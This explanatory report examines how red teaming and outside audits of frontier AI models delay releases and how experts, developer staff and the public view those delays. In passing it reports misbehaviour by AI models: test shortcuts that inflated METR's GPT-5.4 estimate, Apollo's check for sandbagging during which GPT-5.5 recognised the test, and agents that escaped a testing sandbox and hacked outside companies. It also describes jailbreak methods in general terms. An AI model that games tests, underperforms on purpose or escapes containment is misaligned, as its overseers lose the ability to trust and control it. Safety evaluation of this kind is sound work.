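# Support for red teaming and third-party audits of frontier AI models when they delay releases

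## What are red teaming and third-party audits, and how do they delay a release?

In red teaming, company staff or outsiders deliberately try to make an AI model behave harfully, so that they find its faults before others do. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the company that makes the model examines the model or the company's safety practices for dangers. Both matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document containing a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

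Red teaming and third-party audits both take time. While a developer (a company that trains and releases frontier models) waits for results, it can lose customers to a rival, and people who would have used the new model go without it. Whether people still support testing when it has these effects depends a good deal on which check and which delay they have in mind, and on what counts as support.

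### Testing a model and auditing a company

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general tests. A model that matches the state of the art on the day its training ends therefore stays in that class for about a year, and a six-month delay before release would use up half of that time.

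In the same paper, an evaluation is any measurement of a model or its maker, and verification is the checking of a specific claim. An audit can include both. In an audit, a qualified outsider systematically reviews a company's records, technology and claims, then vouches that the claims are accurate or that the company meets a standard. An outside evaluator, private or public, may only run tests on a model and report the scores.

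Most of those tests are capability evaluations, sets of tasks that measure what a model can do in some area. This definition comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide that government bodies wrote for outside evaluators. A capability evaluation in biology tests whether the model has knowledge that would help a person build a weapon, while red teaming tests whether a determined user could get that knowledge despite the safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of developers, explains in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that red teamers write jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), press the model over a long conversation until it stops refusing, or rephrase a forbidden request until it gets through.

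Not everyone uses "red teaming" in the same sense. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) separates it from "subject-matter expert probing", in which, for example, biologists try out their own scenarios and score how useful the model was. Members of the public who answer a poll about "safety testing" presumably don't make this distinction.

The distinction that matters more for delays is between auditing a model and auditing a company. Tests on a model reveal little about who inside the company may use it before release, how well the company guards it against theft, or whether managers can overrule the safety team. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine all of this, since a model can do harm without ever reaching the public. They also judge that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, when nearly all outside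 work consisted of tests on models. (They grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust.)

Most of a company audit can be done without the new model. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews when there is a change such as a new release. Only the extra reviews need to happen after a model is finished and before it launches. So someone who supports "third-party audits" may be supporting reviews that don't delay a release. The White House promise refers to an "auditor or evaluator", which could cover reviews that cause a delay or reviews that don't.

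### One pre-release test, step by step

Much of the work can start before the model is ready. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends preregistration, in which evaluators write down, review and approve their experiments, and even draft the report of results, before they start working with the new model. They can choose the tasks, write the code and decide how to score the answers while the developer is still training the model. Meanwhile, lawyers can settle the non-disclosure agreement that OpenAI requires of outside assessors.

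The testing window runs from when a tester first gets access to the model until the day of release. Testers want a version as close as possible to the one users will get, and that version exists only near the end of development. To let testing start earlier, developers hand over checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in its training. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys developers about safety, that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. Tests on an early checkpoint can run while the developer is still working on the model. But later training can change what the model does, so someone has to repeat the important tests on the launch candidate.

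To test a model well, testers may also need a version that the public will never see. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit SecureBio had access to several checkpoints of OpenAI's model, a representative launch candidate, and a variant without any trained refusals. One task was to design genetic sequences that evade the screening tools of companies that make DNA to order. The launch candidate refused, so testing it alone would not have shown how capable the model was at the task. The variant without refusals set a new high score, though with a method that SecureBio considers inconvenient for a criminal in practice.

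Evaluators first try to draw out the model's full abilities, which is called capability elicitation. They repeatedly adjust the instructions, the tools and the amount of reasoning the model may do, based on the results of each round. To keep this tuning from skewing the final score, they tune on one part of the tasks and keep another part unseen until the end. The International Network suggests a split of roughly 70–80% and 20–30%, plus a handful of items for first experiments. Because each round depends on the one before, extra staff can shorten this step only so far, though separate teams can work on biology and hacking at the same time. Red teaming by hand is also slow. The Frontier Model Forum notes that it takes substantial time and resources and that the outcome depends heavily on the testers' skill.

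Elicitation also has no obvious stopping point. In hacking exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process and produce raised performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest amount the institute tried. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which reports the result, advises evaluators to call such a score a lower bound. Evaluators can still run a test in a short window, but the lower bound will be lower, and a reader who sees only the score may not notice.

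Analysis takes time because a score can be too high or too low. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes through shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Other findings are hard to interpret quickly. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose if high scores might block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test. Evaluators can save time by reading transcripts while later tests are still running and by using other AI models to scan them for cheating, but they then have to check a sample of the scanner's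 judgments by hand.

The evaluator's report hardly has to delay a release if the evaluator tells the developer about serious findings immediately. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, and OpenAI reviews and approves what its contracted assessors publish. Both reviews can happen after release, in which case the public learns the results after the developer has already decided to release the model.

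Fixes and retests have to happen in sequence, because a fix can't be retested until it exists. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the developer decides. A fix can be as small as a new filter around the model or as large as further training. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits tests by the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with "concrete improvements" in the company's systems. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the company rechecked that its safeguards still blocked every jailbreak from earlier rounds and then began a new wave of red teaming, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

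The release decision comes last. Most developers make it under a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they will do at each risk level. The Frontier Model Forum describes two stages: staff first ask whether the model crosses a dangerous capability threshold and, if it does, whether the safeguards reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The developer may then choose a staged release, in which a small group gets the model first and access widens later, so that some testing can run alongside early use. SecureBio measured the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol only after its limited release, so some customers had the model before anyone knew that it refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, where the best models refuse over 90%. By contrast, OpenAI required Astra to pass a "blocking" evaluation of its behaviour before staff could use it internally.

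Outsiders can also check the developer's own tests instead of running new ones. The Frontier Model Forum says a review of methods works best early, while the developer can still change the design. A review of the whole argument from test results to "safe to release" usually comes at the end, when it is most likely to delay the release. Even a review of methods can take several weeks, as it did for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI changed its procedure as a result of that review.

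*Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023), an early statement of what outside testing requires, proposed at least six months of outside scrutiny or red teaming before deployment. One evaluator told NPR that evaluators today often get 10 to 14 days' notice.

### Three different delays

A developer can plan for the delay caused by the testing window. If evaluators need four weeks with a near-final model, the developer can schedule four weeks, and the delay is shorter if evaluators have already done some of the testing on early checkpoints. But the testing window delays every model, including those in which testers find nothing.

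Repair starts once someone finds a fault. No one can predict how long the repair will take, but the delay has a specific reason and ends when a retest shows that the fault is fixed.

A hold is a release that a developer postpones, restricts or cancels because of what testing found or could not rule out. The contested holds are those over a risk that testers have neither shown to be real nor ruled out. One example, by OpenAI's own account, is its model Astra. On 7 August, after a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did have them, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had by then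 delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards, and it planned to restrict the most advanced hacking functions at launch.

Holds over unresolved risks are the hardest of these delays both to defend and to dismiss, because testers can show that a model has an ability much more easily than that it lacks one. The Frontier Model Forum lists treating missing evidence as proof of safety among the common errors in developers' reasoning. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to generalize from test results to other settings. Supporters of holds see this uncertainty as a reason to wait. Opponents can reply that such tests always leave some doubt, so a company that waited for certainty would never release anything. Thresholds in safety frameworks are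 an attempt to settle this argument in advance, but someone still has to judge how much doubt is acceptable.

A person can consistently accept one of these delays and oppose another. An engineer may support a delay to repair a known fault but object to holding a model back over a danger nobody has demonstrated. A company may prefer a fixed window for everyone, which it can plan around, to a hold with no end date. Someone who considers routine tests a formality may oppose a compulsory window but still want the release halted when red teamers break the safeguards. If a pollster asks only about "delay" or "slowing down", the answers won't show which delays people accept.

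### What "popular" can mean

Testing is popular in principle if most people support it when a pollster asks about it without mentioning any drawbacks. It is popular despite its drawbacks if most people still support it after hearing what they are, such as months of waiting or the loss of a lead over foreign competitors. It is popular in practice if developers keep doing it under commercial pressure, when a launch date is close and a rival has just released something better. Strong support in one sense does not guarantee support in the others.

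Poll answers are stated preferences, while choices that require giving something up show revealed preferences. Comparing the two needs care here because polls record what the public or experts want, but a few companies decide when to launch. A developer's decision to cut its tests short does not show whether the public would have waited. A delay is also ambiguous evidence, because a company may cite safety when it would have postponed the launch anyway for lack of computing power or because the product was not ready.

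The examples below are invented, to show how the terms differ:

- Stated preference: a respondent tells a pollster that outsiders should test every frontier model before release.
- Revealed preference: a developer learns of an unresolved fault a week before launch, and either ships or waits.
- A counterargument question gives the case for and against a policy before asking for support: "Supporters say mandatory tests would catch dangerous faults; opponents say they would let China catch up. Are you for or against?"
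- A forced-choice question makes respondents choose between two goods: "Which matters more, getting new AI models quickly or having outsiders test them first?"
- In a conjoint experiment respondents compare proposals whose features vary at random: an outside audit with a three-month delay for all developers, against in-house tests with no delay.

A counterargument question mentions a drawback of audits but seldom says how large it is. A forced-choice question asks people to rank two goods, which may exaggerate the conflict, since a staged release might give them some of both. A conjoint experiment could measure how much support falls as the delay grows. Because the features of the proposals vary independently, a researcher can compare how often proposals with short and long delays win, averaged over everything else in them. If one-month proposals won 55% of their comparisons and six-month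 proposals won 45%, the five extra months would have reduced support by ten percentage points. That would be the most direct survey evidence on whether people still support audits that postpone a product. Researchers do not yet appear to have published a study that varies the length of a release delay and measures support for audits, so the available evidence comes from less precise kinds of question and from how developers behave.

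## What do experts and developers' own staff say?

Experts almost unanimously support red teaming and outside audits, at least when they are asked without any mention of the drawbacks. The fullest evidence comes from *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023), a survey by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In spring 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, they gave a group of experts 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, using the term for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

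The survey went to 92 people, and 51 answered between 26 April and 8 May. Of these, 25 worked for a developer, 13 in academia and 13 at think tanks or nonprofits, though people could tick more than one sector. Respondents rated statements from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know". They had to rate 30 statements and could skip the other 20, so some results are based on fewer than 40 answers.

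Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that developers should assess the risks of powerful models before deploying them, and the same number supported each of third-party model audits and external red teaming. Most agreed strongly: 92% for risk assessment (mean 1.90), 84% for audits (1.80) and 82% for red teaming (1.76). One person somewhat disagreed with audits, and one strongly disagreed with red teaming.

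But these experts agreed with nearly every statement. On average, 85% agreed with a statement and under 5% disagreed, and only one of the 50 statements (that developers should notify each other before deploying powerful models) failed to get a majority. So 98% is less impressive than it looks in isolation, and the differences between statements are more informative. For example, support was a little weaker for auditing a developer's governance (86% agreement, with a mean of 1.34) than for auditing its models.

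### What the statements leave out

The audit statement reads: "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." The red-teaming statement is nearly the same: "AGI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models." Both include the words "before deploying", so a careful respondent would realise that the release has to wait until the audit or red teaming is done. But neither specifies a length of time or what should happen if the auditors ask for another month. One respondent may have pictured a two-week check, and another the six months of outside scrutiny that Anderljung and colleagues proposed later that year.

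The statement on staged release begins "AGI labs should deploy powerful models in stages" and recommends starting with few applications and users, then adding more as confidence in the model's safety grows. For most customers this is a delay. Even so, 92% of respondents agreed, though only 49% agreed strongly, and the mean was 1.33. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the wording was too general, since the right way to deploy a model depends on the circumstances. Some respondents may also have disliked making users wait. The survey didn't collect reasons, so its results can't confirm either explanation.

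A statement labelled "Safety vs. capabilities" sounds more like a trade-off: a "significant fraction" of a developer's employees "should work on enhancing model safety and alignment rather than capabilities". Nobody disagreed, and 96% agreed. An engineer who works on safety is not improving the product, but a "significant fraction" could mean a tenth of the staff or half of them.

None of the 50 statements mentions a postponed release, lost revenue or a competitor's lead. A few do imply that a developer gives something up, and the answers to those vary a lot more:

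- "AGI labs should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected." Here 92% agreed and 4% disagreed.
- Developers should treat a significant update like a new model and repeat the risk assessment. 80% agreed and 14% disagreed, although nobody had disagreed with assessing a new model in the first place.
- Developers should not deploy models that are much more capable than any existing ones. Only 57% agreed, and 16% disagreed, the highest share for any statement.

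The contrast between pausing and not deploying resembles the difference between delaying a release over a known danger and holding it over an unresolved one. Nearly everyone accepts a stop when the statement includes a dangerous finding, but support is much weaker when the only reason for holding a model back is that it is far ahead of the others. This is suggestive at best, because only 37 people rated the statement on capability jumps, and they may have objected to it for other reasons, such as that somebody has to release the next big advance eventually. The disagreement over updates might be about time, since developers update their models often, or respondents may have thought that updates are less risky.

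Schuett and colleagues think their abstract wording probably raised agreement. They also note that they didn't say when developers should adopt each practice, so someone who strongly agreed may have meant "now" or "as we approach AGI".

### Are staff wary of outsiders?

The 25 respondents who work for developers were no less supportive of audits than the academics and civil-society respondents, even though audits could delay their employers' releases. The table compares the groups' mean ratings.

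| Practice | All who agreed | Mean, developers' staff | Mean, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before deployment | 98% | 1.96 | 1.82 |
| Third-party model audits | 98% | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| External red teams | 98% | 1.76 | 1.73 |
| Staged release | 92% | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| Pausing if dangerous capabilities appear | 92% | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Access for independent researchers after release | 84% | 1.38 | 0.90 |
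| Registering large training runs with a state body | 78% | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notifying a state body before deployment | 73% | 0.55 | 1.23 |
| Letting other developers' researchers examine a model before deployment | 59% | 1.22 | 0.25 |

The groups are practically identical on audits and red teaming, but staff are much less keen on notifying a state body before deployment. An objection to outsiders having a say over releases would not explain the rest of the table very well. Staff were far keener than the others on giving researchers from a rival company early access to a model, though those researchers are also outsiders and could raise objections before launch. Staff were also less enthusiastic about an internal audit team (1.12 against 1.55), which involves no outsiders. The statement on notification is only that developers should tell "appropriate state actors" before they deploy powerful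 models, which doesn't give those actors a veto.

A narrower reading, that staff were wary of involving governments and somewhat less willing to commit to a pause, fits the table better, but the numbers are too small to establish it. Schuett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any single statement. The gap on notifying a state body is a bit more than twice its standard error (a measure of how far chance alone could move the result). Even if both groups held the same views, about one gap that large would turn up among 50 comparisons.

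The paper does report that staff agreed significantly more than other respondents, with a mean of 1.54 across all statements, compared with 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society. This result is also somewhat suspect. The 50 separate means in the paper's appendix average about 1.4 for both staff and everyone else, so it is hard to see where the gap comes from. The test also pooled all the ratings, although each person had supplied dozens of them. The safest conclusion is that developers' staff in this sample supported audits and red teaming as strongly as other experts did.

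The respondents who work at AI developers may not resemble their colleagues. The researchers chose people for their expertise in AI safety and governance, and they acknowledge a bias towards experts they already knew. Thirty-three respondents agreed to be named. Eleven of those gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one gave Anthropic and none gave OpenAI. Several of the eleven work on safety. A salesperson or a product manager close to a launch might well answer differently.

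The survey's date also matters, because respondents were mostly approving of audits they had never had to wait for. In May 2023, OpenAI had announced plans to commission third-party model audits, but Schuett and colleagues could find no similar statement from Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

When the format allowed it, the same circle of experts raised costs that the 98% figure does not reflect. The researchers held a workshop for the people they had invited, and 21 attended. Asked what might stop good practices from spreading, participants mentioned that a developer might trade profit for safety only if others did too. They also mentioned the incentive to race, on the reasoning that a less responsible actor will get there first otherwise. Several survey respondents added that developers need to balance profits against benefits to society.

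### Later evidence from researchers and officials

More recent work covers related questions. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that do AI research. Seven worked for a frontier developer at the time, and four had done so before. Nearly all of the 25 favoured transparency-based measures, but they split over whether regulators should set "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when a system crosses them.

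These researchers agreed that developers should publish what they know about a model, which can be done without moving the launch date. They disagreed about red lines, which could cause long delays because they are useful only if crossing one stops something. These results don't show a decline from the 92% who backed pausing in 2023, because both the questions and the people were different. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 took part. They recruited some through personal contacts and looked for others who had written about self-improving AI.

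The interviews also point to a problem with checks that apply just before public release, which would miss models that developers only use internally. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected developers to reserve models that can speed up AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected them to release such models to the public. Those who expected releases often cited financial reasons. One startup founder said that "holding a model back is expensive", because developers have to show investors that revenue is growing.

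A survey of local US officials has a larger sample, but its questions are less relevant. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler et al., 2025) reports responses from 524 elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two waves, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. 72% of officials said that rules to ensure that deployed AI systems are safe, robust and fair would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050.

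Only 52% backed audits for bias in AI systems used in hiring. Officials may like the goal of safe AI more than they like auditing, but the two items also differ in subject, and many people may see hiring bias as a smaller problem or a partisan one. More than half of these officials also said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. The paper is from 2025, but the answers are about as old as those from Schuett's experts, and they concern AI in general rather than frontier models.

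### When a launch is close

Interviews with people who do safety and ethics work inside companies give more direct evidence of how that work conflicts with launch dates, because these people describe what has happened to them. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 empirical studies of such work, published up to August 2025. "Responsible AI" is their umbrella term for work on fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average.

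The review describes progress. In studies from before 2022, practitioners had often never heard of the tools researchers showed them, while in later studies many were already using such tools at work. Some recent studies found that leading companies now require AI tools to meet set risk thresholds before deployment. A few found that managers now judge staff partly on how well they document a model's evaluation, so staff are less likely to be doing this work as a favour.

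But Deng and colleagues report that practitioners get little time for evaluation and meet resistance from leadership when the work would delay a launch. Practitioners also struggle to keep documentation up to date because models change so fast. Teams tend to consult users only after the core features are finished, when a serious complaint is hardest to act on. In one reviewed study of healthcare AI, outside medical experts worried that prioritizing speed to market conflicted with standards of patient care.

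*Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, a 2026 comparison of four organisations, describes a similar pattern. All four had publicly committed to responsible AI and set up governance structures for it, and none openly rejected the principles. As competition grew, pressure to deploy quickly increased at each one, and staff had fewer opportunities to raise concerns with people who could act on them. If that is typical, a survey of such an organisation would find high support for safety testing throughout, even when the testing had the least influence.

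It is unclear how typical this is. All four cases involved competitive pressure, so they don't show what happens to ethics staff without it. The studies in Deng's review cover the technology industry broadly, and probably few of the projects their participants describe involved a frontier model. The people interviewed also tend to be those whose work was cut short. A manager who overruled them might say that the remaining concerns were minor, or that the team had asked for more time at every launch. Such interviews are good evidence that the conflict exists and that safety staff often feel they lose it, but they don't show how often a delay would have been justified.

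### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published a letter warning that developers may soon automate AI research and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

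*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as a way to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". The workers' letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It also does not call for audits or red teaming, and it mentions frontier releases only to say that the effort should build on existing work to monitor them. The letter is indirectly relevant because people who think that society may need to "buy time" to deal with risks presumably accept that some models would then arrive later.

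In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatures on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. The entries included 533 from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI's, 191 from Google's and 62 from Meta's. The total was 1,324 in early August, according to the blogger Willison (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed, but so did a recruiter and an account executive, so the list isn't confined to safety researchers.

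The blogger thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it as companies. Anthropic was warmer, saying that it supported the letter and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI said only that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it, and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

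The letter's more than 1,300 signatures are, in one important respect, worse evidence than the survey's 51 questionnaires. Schuett and colleagues knew whom they had asked, and their respondents could disagree, but nobody can tell how many employees read the letter and decided against signing, or never saw it. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, divided early signature counts by each company's employee count on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, or about 4% altogether. These percentages are rough, because his figure of about 10,000 employees for Google is far too low for the whole company, yet the signatories include someone from its cloud business.

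A 4% signature rate sets only a minimum for support among staff. Employees who didn't sign may still agree, so actual support could be almost anything above that. The differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's employees may be more worried than Google's, or they may have found it easier to sign something that their chief executive had signed. An anonymous survey of 300 randomly chosen employees, with an option to disagree, would be more informative than another thousand signatures.

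The letter's wording also makes the number of signatories harder to interpret. Thezvi argues that the drafters were right to separate preparing for a slowdown from demanding one, and to leave the scale of the danger vague, because this allowed more people to sign. That is probably true, and it means the signatories do not all want the same thing. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, does not know whether slowing down will ever be necessary but thinks it is negligent to have no plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, criticised the letter for playing down the risks.

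The signatories do agree that no company can easily slow down by itself. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by going fast whatever the others do, although all might prefer that everyone went slower. An employee can therefore sign the letter and still oppose holding back her own employer's next model while a rival releases one. She can also favour pacing but dislike adding more requirements before each step. One signatory at OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, hoped for coordination but promised to resist a "bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates to proceed".

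## Does public support hold when people hear that testing slows AI?

Most Americans support testing AI models before release, even after hearing opponents' arguments. Support is 82% and 89% in two polls that mention no drawback, and 59% to 71% in one that gives a counterargument to each proposal. It is hard to tell how much of that gap comes from the prospect of slower AI, because the polls also differ in who would do the testing, the answers offered and who paid for them.

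### Questions that mention no drawback

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults whether they supported or opposed a list of possible AI regulations. One would require developers to have their "most powerful AI systems reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Of the respondents, 89% supported this and 12% opposed it (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). The question comes close to describing a third-party audit but, like the statements in Schuett and colleagues' survey of experts, it only implies a delay.

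The company also asked the same people about letting the federal government block a release if the system "is found to pose a risk". Support was slightly lower, with 81% in favor and 19% opposed. The question did not cover risks that testers had not found but couldn't rule out.

The Institute for Family Studies' *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test* reports on a poll of 1,000 Americans, run with YouGov on 7 May 2026, when the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release. The institute paraphrases its question as asking about the White House's proposal to vet AI systems for safety. Among voters, 82% supported the proposal, 4% opposed it and 14% were neutral. Support was 90% among Donald Trump's voters and 79% among Kamala Harris's.

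An older poll is a useful comparison because it offered an "unsure" answer and named no drawback. In October 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure. Requiring proof of safety is much stricter than requiring a test, which may have lowered support. But respondents had just answered a question about AI helping to develop weapons or blackmailing users, which may have made them more cautious.

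### Questions that give the case against

The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that TIME described in 2024 as advocating "a more cautious path" in AI development, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. It put three proposals for testing to them, each with a short argument from supporters and one from critics. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the wording:

- Government experts test the most advanced models before release for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. Supporters say the government would catch serious risks early. Critics say this could "slow down American AI development" and hand the government "too much influence over private technology companies". The question was: "Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models?" 59% supported it and 23% opposed it.
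- An executive order creates a "more formal safety review process" before release. Supporters compare this with checks on other products that could endanger the public. Opponents warn of red tape, slower innovation, and officials with "too much control over which AI products reach the public". 65% supported the review and 19% opposed it.
- A bill in Congress requires companies that build the most powerful systems to test them before release, including for use as weapons. Supporters say it would prevent large-scale harm and stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology. Opponents say it would "slow innovation and give the government too much control over AI development". 71% supported the bill and 13% opposed it.

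The institute also asked, "Which approach to reviewing advanced AI models would you prefer?" The options were voluntary review, in which companies could choose whether to let the federal government test their models before release, and required review, in which they would have to submit them. Respondents preferred required review by 65% to 22%, with 14% unsure. The question mentioned no drawbacks, although respondents had probably just read the criticisms of the first two proposals. It also had no option for rejecting review altogether. More people chose required government review (65%) than had supported government testing at all (59%), so at least 6% of respondents chose required review without having supported government testing. Answers evidently depend a good deal on the question's format.

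A poll from the previous year suggests that an approval stage, the part most likely to delay a launch, doesn't put many people off. In January 2025, the institute asked 1,228 people to choose between no regulation and a package of safety rules that required a government board to approve models before deployment. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 73% chose the package and 7% chose no regulation. In June 2026, 78% chose a similar package without the approval board and 8% chose no regulation. The comparison is limited because no regulation is an unpopular alternative and the polls were 17 months apart.

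The institute's three counterarguments all combine slower AI with government power, whereas a Quinnipiac question mentions only the slower pace. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. The question is about standards, which a developer could meet without an outside test before each release. Unlike the June polls, it also followed a summer of news about AI agents breaking into companies' systems. Even so, the result suggests that approval does not collapse whenever a slowdown is mentioned.

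### When people read a full debate

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave respondents much more information. It surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025, first briefing them on the proposals and then presenting arguments on both sides. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material, partly to ensure the arguments were the strongest available. Respondents judged how convincing each argument was before they gave their own view.

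According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59–69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that "being so cautious will hurt innovation" and that companies can respond to risks faster than the government. More respondents, 77–84%, found the arguments in favour convincing. After considering both sets of arguments, 79% backed a compulsory government test before an AI program goes into use, and 78% backed government audits of programs already in use, with companies required to fix any problems found.

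These figures imply that many people accepted an objection and supported the test anyway. If 59% were convinced by an argument against the test and 79% favoured the test, at least 38% of the sample must have done both, because 59 and 79 add up to 138. For an argument that convinced 69%, the overlap is at least 48%. This is better evidence that support survives criticism than responses to a one-sentence counterargument, which people may skim over.

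However, the survey concerned AI that makes decisions about people in areas such as healthcare, banking, hiring and criminal justice, not frontier models. The proposed test would look for illegal or biased decisions and for security weaknesses, and the government, not an independent firm, would do the audits. People may be more willing to wait for a fairer hiring program than for a better chatbot. Support was nearly the same in the program's March 2024 survey, at 81% for the test and 77% for audits, so it seems stable, but that survey didn't cover frontier models either.

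The table compares the questions. All figures are percentages, and the drawbacks are those mentioned in the question or in the arguments that came with it.

| Poll and date | Sample | What respondents judged | Cost named | Support | Oppose | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Review by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | None | 89 | 12 | Not offered |
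| Institute for Family Studies, May 2026 | 1,000 Americans | White House proposal to vet AI systems for safety (paraphrase) | None | 82 | 4 | 14 (neutral) |
| Demand Progress, October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Companies must "prove their systems are safe" before release | None | 76 | 12 | 12 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | "government safety testing on AI models" | Slower AI, government influence | 59 | 23 | 18 |
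| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same | "formal safety review for advanced AI models" | Red tape, slower innovation, government control | 65 | 19 | 15 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same | Bill requiring companies to test before release | Slower innovation, government control | 71 | 13 | 16 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Same | Required or voluntary government review | None | 65 (required) | 22 (voluntary) | 14 |
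| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Independent safety standards for AI companies | Slower AI | 86 | 9 | 5 (no answer) |
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 1,202 adults | Government test before decision-making AI goes into use | Harm to innovation, slower response to risks | 79 | – | – |
| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | Same | Government audits of decision-making AI already in use | Same | 78 | – | – |

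### Why the fall is not a measured effect

The drop in support depends on which polls are compared. It is 30 points between Verasight's 89% and the 59% for government testing, but only 11 between the Institute for Family Studies' 82% and the 71% for the bill. Support averages about 86% in the two polls that mention no drawback and about 65% across the three questions that include a counterargument, a difference of roughly 20 points. This average difference means little, because the pollsters changed several things at once.

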